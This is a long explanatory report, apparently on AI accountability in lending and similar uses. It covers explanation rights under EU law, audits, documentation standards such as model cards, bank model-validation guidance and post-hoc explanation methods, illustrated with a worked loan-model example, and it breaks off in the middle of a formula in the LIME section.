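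In February 2025 the Court of Justice chose a different standard. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets that standard. But the company can't refuse to explain because the model is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The declined applicant in the loan example could be told, "We would have approved you with no missed payments, or with an income of 100,000."

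That sentence is probably more useful to the applicant than the formula would be. It is much less useful to an auditor, because it covers one person and doesn't show whether the model also penalises a postcode. The word "actually" matters too, because if software generates a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, the company hasn't explained what it applied. The applicant has no obvious way to find that out.

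The Court's ruling on trade secrets partly addresses this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. So officials and judges outside the company can obtain the formula, but they may need an expert to understand it.

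Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. People can use it against the deployer, so a borrower would go to the bank even if another company had built the model. The European Commission's *Article 86* page says the explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone whom a loan officer refused after looking at a score. However, it applies only where no other EU law already provides such a right, so a commentary published by AlgoSoc says its practical effect is likely to be limited.

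It isn't clear who can use Article 86 today. The Omnibus kept the article's start date of August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For now, a borrower can rely more safely on the GDPR. The Commission has proposed changes to that law too, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that they are still under negotiation.

For decades, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required lenders that decline an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Lenders do this in a letter called an adverse-action notice. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

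The commentary allows several ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons. Suppose people who only just qualify for the bank's loans have an average debt ratio of 0.5, while the average for all applicants is 0.3. Our applicant's 0.4 is better than the first average but worse than the second, so "debt ratio too high" could appear in a letter based on the second method but not in one based on the first. Both letters would be lawful, and the bank would not have to state in either how much less debt would have been enough.

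### Powers to force a change

The AI Act gives its strongest powers over a faulty model to public authorities. If a high-risk system presents a risk and breaks the rules, Article 79 requires the national authority to order the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within 15 working days. The company should be able to change a cut-off in that time, but it may not be able to retrain and retest a complicated model, and would then have to stop offering it.

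Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, based on an initial finding that the provider broke the Act. For systems that it alone supervises, the AI Office can fine a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day the company ignores an order. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day.

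An authority with these powers still can't alter the weights itself. It orders the company to comply, and the company usually works out how. The AI Office must tell the company which measures it is considering before it makes a final decision, and the company can offer commitments that the office may make binding. A good diagnosis helps officials ask for more specific changes at this stage. If they know that the weight on missed payments is too harsh, for example, they can ask the company to change that weight rather than just to refuse fewer people.

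The high-risk rules also contain a large exception for older systems. If a system is on the market before the rules start to apply, it is covered only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting the requirements. The bank also has a reason to avoid major repairs, since a significant redesign would make all the requirements apply to the model.

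Under Article 25, a company also takes on the provider's legal duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies that system, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A modification is substantial if the original provider's assessment didn't plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Suppose a bank buys the loan model from a vendor. If the vendor designed the cut-off to be adjustable, the bank can probably move it without becoming the provider. If the bank rewrites the weight on missed payments, it might well become the provider.

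The Omnibus requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation and targeted access for testing, and to disclose known limitations and failures. The original provider is exempt if it clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. These rules also start to apply with the rest of the high-risk regime. Commission guidelines from 2025 set a much higher threshold for general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

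### Do compulsory audits change anything?

Supporters of compulsory audits often compare them with financial audits. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. Without an outside check, the public has to rely on an AI company's own claim that it follows its safety rules.

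Enron's auditor was large and respected, but it was paid by Enron and approved the company's misleading accounts. Illinois has tried to limit this danger by barring the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and by barring payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

AI auditors also lack the shared standards that accountants have. SB 315 requires them to follow generally accepted auditing standards, yet the Transparency Coalition itself says that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from the US standards institute NIST. Other states are working on rules for auditors first. California is setting up a register that auditors must join and working groups to write standards, and Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system.

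The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed rules could overlook the most important harms and protect companies more than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, which it describes as too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law requires a yearly audit comparing how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. It doesn't require anyone to find out why the rates differ, or require employers to stop using the software if the differences are large.

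Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, regards an audit as a source of information, which leads to accountability only if someone else understands it and acts on it. How useful the information is depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods.

Audits under the Illinois law seem more likely to find that a developer broke its own safety commitments than that its model is faulty. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, and members of the public can't sue under it. A developer that wrote a modest safety plan and followed it could pass even if its model had a serious fault. The European Commission has much stronger powers, since it can both inspect a general-purpose model and order a change. But it chooses which models to evaluate and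 could leave one unexamined for years, while the Illinois audits must take place every year.

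## What must the developer write down?

A legal right to see a developer's documents is of little use if the developer never wrote them. Training turns thousands of past cases into a set of weights, and most of the decisions people made in the process can't be recovered from those weights. Even an auditor with white-box access therefore needs written records.

### What an auditor can't recover from the model

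The loan model's weight of −0.9 shows how much a missed payment counts against an applicant. But the formula doesn't show what kind of loan the bank built it for, so an auditor can't tell whether using it for mortgages is a misuse. It also doesn't show where the past loans came from, or who decided that a borrower had failed to repay. Lenders usually know repayment outcomes only for the people they lent to, so everyone the bank refused is probably missing from the training data.

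*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says developers should record how they filled in missing values and what the filled-in values mean. Suppose the bank entered zero missed payments for people with no credit history. A zero would then sometimes mean "always paid on time" and sometimes "no payment record", and the formula would treat both the same way.

The developer must write down which alternatives it tried and rejected, which failures it found in testing, and what it changed between versions, because no one else knows these things. It must also record the cut-offs, filters and standing instructions around the model, which aren't in the model's weights.

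### The main formats

Electronics manufacturers supply each component with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should have one too. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions in the proposed datasheet, about why its creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. One of the questions listed in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) is whether the data include every possible case or only a sample, and the answer should reveal the missing loan applicants. The creators decide who sees the answers, so a bank may never share the datasheet for its private data with outsiders.

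Margaret Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card, a short document about a trained model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine sections. Most of them cover what the model is, what it is for, which data the developer used to train and test it, how the developer measured performance, and any ethical concerns or warnings. A section called "factors" lists the groups or conditions that might affect performance, and another gives separate results for each, so readers can see when a model with a good average does badly for one group. The first two cards described a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). Many developers publish cards alongside their models on the platform Hugging Face, where anyone can read them.

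Leading AI laboratories now publish system cards when they release major models. A system card covers the model and its safeguards, and consists largely of test results on what the model can do, whether it helps with dangerous tasks, and how easily users get around its filters. Anyone can read the cards, but they have no common template, so each company decides what to include.

The technical file in Annex IV of the EU AI Act is much closer to what an auditor would ask for. The provider of a high-risk system must describe its intended purpose, its versions, the software it interacts with and the reasons for the main design choices. The provider must also explain where the training data came from and how they were selected and labelled, and include test logs, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes and changes over the system's lifetime. The provider must keep the file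 for ten years and show it on request to the authorities, who must protect its confidential contents. A bank that buys the system is entitled to instructions for use but not to the whole file, and a rejected borrower is entitled to neither. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so no provider has to produce the file before December 2027.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a Model Documentation Form. The developer uses it to record the model's architecture and size, licence, intended uses, training process, data sources, computing power and energy use, along with evidence of the model's identity, such as a hash. The form marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build products on the model. Those companies receive their items automatically, while the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs. The public has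 no right to see the form, although the AI Act separately requires a public summary of the training data.

### A specimen entry for the loan model

A bank could document the loan model in a few lines. The details here are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Personal loans of up to 20,000 |
| Training data | 40,000 loans made in the bank's branches, 2016–2019 |
| Label | "Not repaid" means that a branch manager sent the account to debt collectors within two years |
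| Left out | Applicants the bank refused |
| Missing values | No credit history counts as zero missed payments |
| Rejected alternative | 500 decision trees: slightly more accurate, but staff couldn't explain the refusals |
| Known failure | Too pessimistic about people with irregular incomes |
| Version | 1.2, in use since March 2020; version 1.1 had a cut-off of 0.45 |
| Surrounding software | Approves at a probability of 0.5 or more; loan officers may override |

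The label should worry an auditor, because it reflects what managers did as well as what borrowers did. Suppose 10 in every 100 borrowers fall seriously behind in both the north and the south. Northern managers send nine of the ten to debt collectors, and southern managers send three. The training data show a failure rate of 9% in the north and 3% in the south, though the true rate is 10% in both. The formula has no input for region, but if northerners earn less, training will attribute part of the gap to income and give income too much weight. Ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal this, since the test cases would carry the same biased label. An auditor who had read the entry would know to ask for each branch's referral rate.

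The dates suggest another fault, a population shift, meaning that the people the model now scores differ from those it learned from. Suppose wages and prices have risen by a quarter since the bank made those loans. An applicant with an income of 55,000, a debt ratio of 0.4 and one missed payment scores exactly zero, so the bank approves the loan. But 55,000 today buys what 44,000 did then. With 44,000 in the formula, the score is −0.22 and the bank would refuse the loan, so it has become more lenient without anyone deciding that it should.

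No such entry would reveal a pattern that the developer hadn't noticed. The loan formula can't contain a hidden pattern, because each missed payment lowers every applicant's score by the same 0.9. But suppose the bank had chosen the 500 trees. Only 12 of the 40,000 borrowers had an income above 150,000 and a missed payment, and nine of them didn't repay. The trees might learn to refuse everyone like them, while approving people with half the income and the same missed payment. This is called an interaction, which means that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. It would affect 0.03% of the cases in the file, too few to show up in an accuracy figure, and an honest developer could fill in every line of the entry without mentioning it. An auditor would have to test the model or look inside it to find the interaction.

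### How complete are the documents developers publish?

Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face for *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, but the cards varied greatly in how much they disclosed. Developers filled in the training section most often and rarely completed the sections on evaluation and limitations, where an auditor would look for known failures. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that downloads increased moderately, so developers may benefit from writing detailed cards.

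*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards from the same platform and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, but any detail on interpretability in fewer than 20%. The sample is much smaller than the earlier one, and naming a metric takes less work than reporting a proper evaluation, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of better documentation.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what large AI companies disclose, using 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or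 what they did to reduce those risks.

The trend is less clear than it looks from the averages. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a new procedure in which companies sent in reports, and the 2025 edition changed both the indicators and the set of companies. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score might partly reflect memorised answers.

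Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable models with downloadable weights. None came with the account of training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. An auditor can therefore have a complete copy of a model and still not know what its developer trained it on.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded five of the public training data summaries that the AI Act requires. Four passed, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. As of March, OpenAI, Google and xAI hadn't published any. The Commission couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August, so these findings show how the companies behaved when they faced no immediate penalty.

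### The American rule on clinical software

The United States required documentation for some medical software, then decided to end the requirement. Hospitals' electronic record systems often contain predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, certified record software that offered such a tool had to provide 31 "source attributes" for it. These included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, performance and monitoring plans. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes them as plain-language information that users could open within the software. The rule gave access to a limited set of identified users, according to Healthcare Dive, so patients and outside researchers had no right to see the attributes.

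In December 2025 ONC, the federal office responsible, proposed to abolish the attributes because it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one (Federal Register, 2025). Software developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. ONC had predicted that better sepsis tools alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now found no sign of such benefits. It also accepted that the rule was uneven, because companies selling similar tools without certification didn't have to comply.

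The lack of public evidence is weaker support than it seems, because the attributes had been available for less than a year and a hospital that turned down a tool after reading them would have had little reason to announce it. Critics also thought ONC was considering the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the real audience was hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

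ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts but kept this one. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the final rule of 28 October 2026 removes all the source attributes and a duty to manage the tools' risks, effective 28 December. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get it. ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes.

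Nonalgorithmic gives an example of why it matters who pays for a tool. In a Medicare pilot, AI vendors screen requests for treatment and receive part of the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. An auditor who saw only the AI's decisions might notice that it was strict but wouldn't learn that the vendor profited from denials.

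### Cost, trade secrets and stale documents

Developers object that this documentation is expensive. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* gives them some support. It provides full datasheets for three well-known datasets, including one of German credit records, but concludes that doing the same for many more wasn't feasible with limited resources, and it introduces a shorter "data brief" instead. But that work meant reconstructing the history of other people's data, which is harder than keeping notes while building a model. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that small open-source teams have published good training-data summaries, so much richer companies should be able to.

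Trade secrets are a more serious objection, since competitors could learn from a detailed account of a model's training data. The usual reply is to show different things to different readers, as the EU's form does. This protects the secrets, but the public must then rely on officials to read the file and act on it. IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but disclosure may do more harm to companies whose main advantage is how they train their models. Developers may also have a legal reason for silence, because a written list of known failures could help someone suing them.

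Documents can also go out of date, for example when the company retrains the model or changes its filters. One remedy is to write a separate entry for each version, tied to the model's hash, and keep the old entries so that an auditor can compare what the vendor promised with what the tool later did. Signatories to the EU code must keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release. But the loan model's entry became misleading because wages rose, even though the model stayed the same. To catch that, the bank would also need to write down when someone must check the entry again, for example every year or whenever average wages have risen by 5%.

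## How do banks review models their reviewers did not build?

In large American banks, validators read a model's documents, test the model and insist on repairs. Their routine comes from guidance that two federal regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's reference number. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017 with minor changes. In April 2026 all three replaced it with a shorter and looser text, SR 26-2. SR 11-7 is still worth reading closely because it explains in detail how to review a model that somebody else built.

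### What makes a challenge effective?

The central idea in bank model review in 2011 was "effective challenge". The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

Validators have better incentives if they neither built the model nor use it, and if the bank pays them for the quality of their reviews. The regulators didn't want to leave validation to a model's users, who are less likely to question results that benefit them. A lending team with a sales target, for example, has little reason to complain that a model approves too many loans. Competence means knowing both the business and the mathematics. Influence means that validators have the authority to challenge developers,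 and that their managers have enough standing to make sure someone fixes the problems they find. The regulators suggested judging influence by results, such as changes the bank made to models after validation.

An external auditor may have better incentives than a validator, whose employer profits from the model. But the validator usually has much more influence, as well as access to the code, the data and the developers.

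The 2011 guidance also required documentation detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. A bank could test this by giving the documentation to a competent colleague from another department. Because developers who know a model well may not see the point of writing everything down, the regulators told banks to give them a reason to do it.

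Validation has three parts. A review of conceptual soundness examines whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works properly and that people use it as intended. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened.

### Validating the loan model

Suppose a validator is reviewing the loan model from the earlier sections. The bank trained it only on loans made in branches, so if half of today's applicants apply online, the validator needs evidence that online borrowers repay much as branch borrowers do.

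The validator also questions the choice of variables and how the formula uses them. The formula subtracts 0.9 from the score for each missed payment, so the first counts as much as the fifth, although the first may just be a forgotten bill. In a logistic regression, subtracting 0.9 from the score multiplies the odds of repayment by e^−0.9, or about 0.41. Suppose that, among past borrowers with similar incomes and debts, 900 in every 1,000 with no missed payments repaid, which gives odds of 9 to 1. The formula then implies that about 785 in 1,000 should repay after one missed payment and about 598 after two. If 650 and 600 actually repaid, the first missed payment matters much more than the second, and the formula is wrong to subtract the same amount for each.

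Reviewers then do a sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs slightly and check that the output changes by a sensible amount. The model gives an applicant with an income of 50,000, a debt ratio of 0.4 and no missed payments a repayment probability of 0.69. If only the income falls, to 40,000, the probability drops to 0.65. But if the debt ratio is debts divided by annual income, the same debts now give a ratio of 0.5, and the probability drops to 0.57. Changing one input at a time would make the model look much less sensitive to a pay cut than it is.

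Changing several inputs together can also reveal interactions. The 500 trees that the bank rejected might refuse anyone with an income above 150,000 and a missed payment. If the validator starts with an applicant who earns 75,000 and has a clean record, neither raising the income above 150,000 nor adding a missed payment leads to a refusal on its own, but making both changes does.

A validator can easily try every combination of a few values when a model has three inputs. Rotterdam's fraud model had 315 inputs, which make 49,455 pairs. Trying five values of each input in every pair takes about 1.2 million runs, and doing the same for every group of three takes about 645 million. Even then, the validator has tested only applicants who differ from one starting applicant in at most three inputs.

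Testing extreme values shows where the model gives implausible results. Someone with an income of a million, a debt ratio of 0.4 and 15 missed payments scores 1 + 20 − 1.2 − 13.5 = 6.3, which gives a repayment probability of 99.8%. The validator could ask the bank to cap the income used in the formula, or to send such cases to a loan officer.

Once the model is in use, monitoring includes checking the data and software around it. For example, if another system starts sending income in single units instead of thousands, an income of 50,000 adds 1,000 to the score instead of 1, and the bank approves almost everyone.

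The 2011 guidance also treats benchmarking as part of monitoring. Benchmarking means comparing a model with another model or source of data. Suppose the validator runs the 500 trees on the last 10,000 applicants, and the trees and the formula disagree on 700 of them. If 450 of those 700 have irregular incomes, that supports the bank's note that the formula is too pessimistic about such people. But disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and the FDIC warns banks not to take too much comfort from agreement. The trees were trained on the same 40,000 loans as the formula, so they would share any bias in how branch managers labelled failures. A credit bureau's score would be a more independent benchmark.

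The third part, outcomes analysis, includes back-testing, which compares the model's forecasts with results from a period the developer didn't use to build it. Suppose the validator takes 3,000 loans from 2023 to people with incomes of about 55,000, and counts how many have failed two years later. As in the previous section, wages and prices have risen by a quarter since the bank made the training loans.

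| Forecast probability of repayment | Loans | Expected failures | Usual range if the forecast is right | Actual failures | Expected failures with incomes at old prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 100 | 81–119 | 127 | 122 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 200 | 175–225 | 229 | 238 |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 400 | 370–430 | 461 | 454 |

All three groups had more failures than chance would normally produce. The validator suspects inflation is the cause, so they divide each income by 1.25 and run the formula again. At an income of 55,000 this lowers the score by 0.22, and the new forecasts fit the results well. Before the bank adopts the change, it should compare the old and new versions on loans from another year, because the validator chose the change after seeing the 2023 results. The validator also has to consider other causes, such as a recession, which can make many borrowers fail at once. The usual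 ranges assume that borrowers fail independently.

Back-testing can't easily show that a model is too harsh, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Overrides, in which loan officers approve applicants the model would reject, provide some of this missing evidence. Suppose officers approved 200 applicants who each had a forecast 0.45 chance of repaying. At that rate 110 would fail to repay, but only 70 did. The FDIC treats overrides that consistently improve results as a sign that a model needs revision. But the officers presumably picked the most promising cases, so the lower number of failures may be due more to their judgement than to a fault in the formula.

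Finally, the validator writes a report on the model's purpose, its limits and the changes required. In this case, the changes might include adjusting incomes for inflation every January, capping very high incomes and fixing the label for failed loans. Under the 2011 guidance, if the faults are serious, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until someone fixes them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because banks normally keep validation reports confidential. Moody's research with Risk.net, reported in *One inventory, one lifecycle*, found that 67% of investment banks, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks called their model governance mature. Mature meant having a central inventory of models, sorting them by risk, and having independent validation and oversight. The banks were rating themselves, and Moody's sells them advice on model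 governance. The figures also don't show how often validators got a model changed, which was the test of influence the regulators suggested.

### When the vendor keeps the code

Many banks buy models, and the vendor may refuse to reveal the code or the weights. The 2011 guidance applied the same principles to these models. Banks were to ask the vendor for evidence about the design, test results and known limitations, and to find out whether the training data resembled their own customers. The regulators expected banks that couldn't see the code to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking.

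Both methods work with black-box access, so they can miss a combination of inputs that nobody thought to try. But a bank has its own customers' repayment records, which most external auditors lack, so it can back-test a model it bought without the vendor's help.

Changing the model is harder, because a validator who finds that a vendor's model penalises missed payments too heavily can't change the weight. The bank can move its cut-off, adjust the scores, restrict the model to certain loans or complain to the vendor. The 2011 guidance also told banks to keep as much knowledge of the model in-house as possible and to have a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it. These preparations would also give the vendor more reason to listen to complaints, since the bank could leave.

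### What the regulators changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies kept the basic routine in SR 26-2 but made the guidance far less specific. It still calls for effective challenge, all three parts of validation, and reviewers with the standing to get a model changed.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic, as in spreadsheets, doesn't count |
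| Which banks | No size limit, though the FDIC later set one of $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Independence | Detailed advice on separating reviewers from developers and on how to pay them | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Frequency | A review of every model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Conceptual soundness | Review of the theory, assumptions, data and choice of variables, with sensitivity analysis where appropriate | Review of design, assumptions and data, but interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than evaluating theory |
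| Documents | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, more sensitivity analysis and benchmarking if the code is hidden, contingency plans | An understanding of the model, with monitoring and outcomes analysis |
| Force | Not formally binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

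The change to documentation matters most for outside reviewers. The new section on it is one short paragraph that mentions continuity of operations, tracking recommendations and managing repairs. A file could serve all three purposes and still make sense only to the team that wrote it. The new text also doesn't mention sensitivity analysis, although a bank could still use it in model testing.

The loan model may no longer count as a model. Its weights come from a statistical method, but anyone can work out the score on a spreadsheet, and a bank might argue that three inputs and four weights aren't "complex".

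Despite the promise of no supervisory criticism, regulators may still act, under a footnote, if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, concludes that banks should be more confident about departing from the guidance when they have a sound reason based on risk. Validators can no longer just tell a reluctant manager that examiners would expect the work, and have to argue that skipping it would be dangerous or illegal.

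In October 2025 the American Bankers Association had called for an update that reflected current practice, with a chance for the public to comment first, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). The regulators made the update without the consultation, as Sullivan & Cromwell note. There is a good argument for some of the changes, since a large bank may have hundreds of models, and reviewing each one every year takes time that validators could spend on the few that affect millions of customers. This doesn't explain the cut to documentation, because the regulators could have kept the old standard for the most important models.

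The agencies have since proposed similar changes to their broader guidance on vendors. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies thought banks had applied the 2023 version too uniformly, regardless of risk. Under the proposal, a bank could accept some remaining risk where it had few alternatives, and non-compliance alone wouldn't trigger supervisory action. The agencies extended the comment period in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance still applies.

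### Generative AI and the missing consultation

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as starting a payment. The agencies excluded both on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, and told banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to address the risks.

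The OCC announced the new guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it also said the agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies don't appear to have published it by early December. The FDIC has issued its own request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

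Examiners haven't waited for the consultation. By June they were asking banks to identify where they use AI in areas such as lending, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The framework advises them to give more weight to the possible consequences of a failure than to how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). For example, a simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that drafts memos.

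The framework has four risk tiers, with real-time credit decisions in the highest. The tier depends partly on whether the bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for the letter it must send a rejected borrower, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Banks don't have to follow the framework, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that it sets no new expectations for them.

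Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's point that a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary or a vendor keeps changing the system. Suppose a validator submits the same application to a language model 50 times, and it recommends approval 46 times and refusal four times. The validator has to measure this variation before testing what happens when an input changes. Otherwise, if the model recommends refusal after a small change to the applicant's income, the validator can't tell whether the change caused it. If the vendor then updates the model, the validator has to repeat these measurements.

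Other countries' rules cover a different range of models. According to Moody's, Britain's SS1/23, a 2023 statement from the Bank of England's regulatory arm, extended model risk management to more decision-support tools and to AI components within a bank's processes. Canada's guideline E-23, which was published in 2025 and takes effect in May 2027, also covers AI models. An international bank may therefore have to validate a tool in London that the American guidance does not cover.

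### Is it enough to test the results?

Google's *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/machine learning-based risk models* (2023) argues that regulators should treat extensive, continuing tests of outcomes as the primary evidence that a complex model is sound, and explanations as useful but secondary. This comes close to the view that a bank's validators may not need to understand a model if its forecasts keep coming true.

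Its main example is software that looks for money laundering. In an older rule-based system, a validator can trace an alert to a rule such as "flag several transfers of round amounts" and judge whether the rule makes sense. A machine-learning model has no such rule. Software can estimate which inputs contributed to one alert, but that doesn't show whether the model as a whole catches enough criminals. Google recommends running the model on old cases with known results, on invented cases with an obvious right answer, and on deliberately strange or hostile inputs. It also recommends that banks rerun earlier versions on new data to see where they differ from the current one, and introduce models gradually.

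These tests are sensible, and Google is right that a convincing reason for one alert gives no information about the launderers the model missed. But Google sells AI services to banks, so it has an interest in how they review models. In the same paper, Google argues that vendors shouldn't have to disclose proprietary details such as code. The paper explicitly excludes consumer lending and generative AI.

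The argument doesn't extend to lending models, because the bank waits two years for results and gets none for the people it refuses. Outcome tests can also miss the biased label and the postcode penalty described earlier, because past results may agree with both. A validator can look for such faults by asking where the data came from and why the formula uses the data as it does. Results are also missing for money-laundering models, since a bank rarely investigates the transactions its model doesn't flag.

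Conceptual review can also miss faults. A validator could have judged the loan model's use of income reasonable without noticing inflation, but the back-test caught that fault. The 2011 guidance called for both kinds of evidence, and the balance between them should depend on how quickly results arrive and whom they leave out. A model that predicts cash withdrawals gets complete results every evening, so its validator can learn most of what matters by comparing forecasts with withdrawals. A credit model's validator can't rely on results to the same extent, because loans take longer to repay or default and the results leave out rejected applicants.

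Under SR 26-2, banks are still expected to do a conceptual review, but they have more room to replace an evaluation of theory with benchmarking or interpretability measures. Benchmarking one unreadable model against another can expose disagreements, but it can't reveal a mistake that both learned from the same data. Interpretability measures include feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. These measures can replace a review of the model's reasoning only if they accurately describe what the model computes.

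## Can a post-hoc explanation show why a model decided as it did?

An auditor can read the reasons for a refusal from the loan formula, but needs a post-hoc explanation to find them for a neural network or the 500-tree model that the bank rejected. Most post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, and others are counterfactual explanations like the one the EU Court of Justice suggested. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, but an unfaithful one can look just as convincing.

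### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME is based on the idea that even a complicated model may behave much like a simple formula near any one case.

The software makes many altered copies of the case, for example by changing an applicant's income or deleting words from a text. It runs the model on every copy, which requires only black-box access. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, and copies that resemble the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that gives the smallest value of

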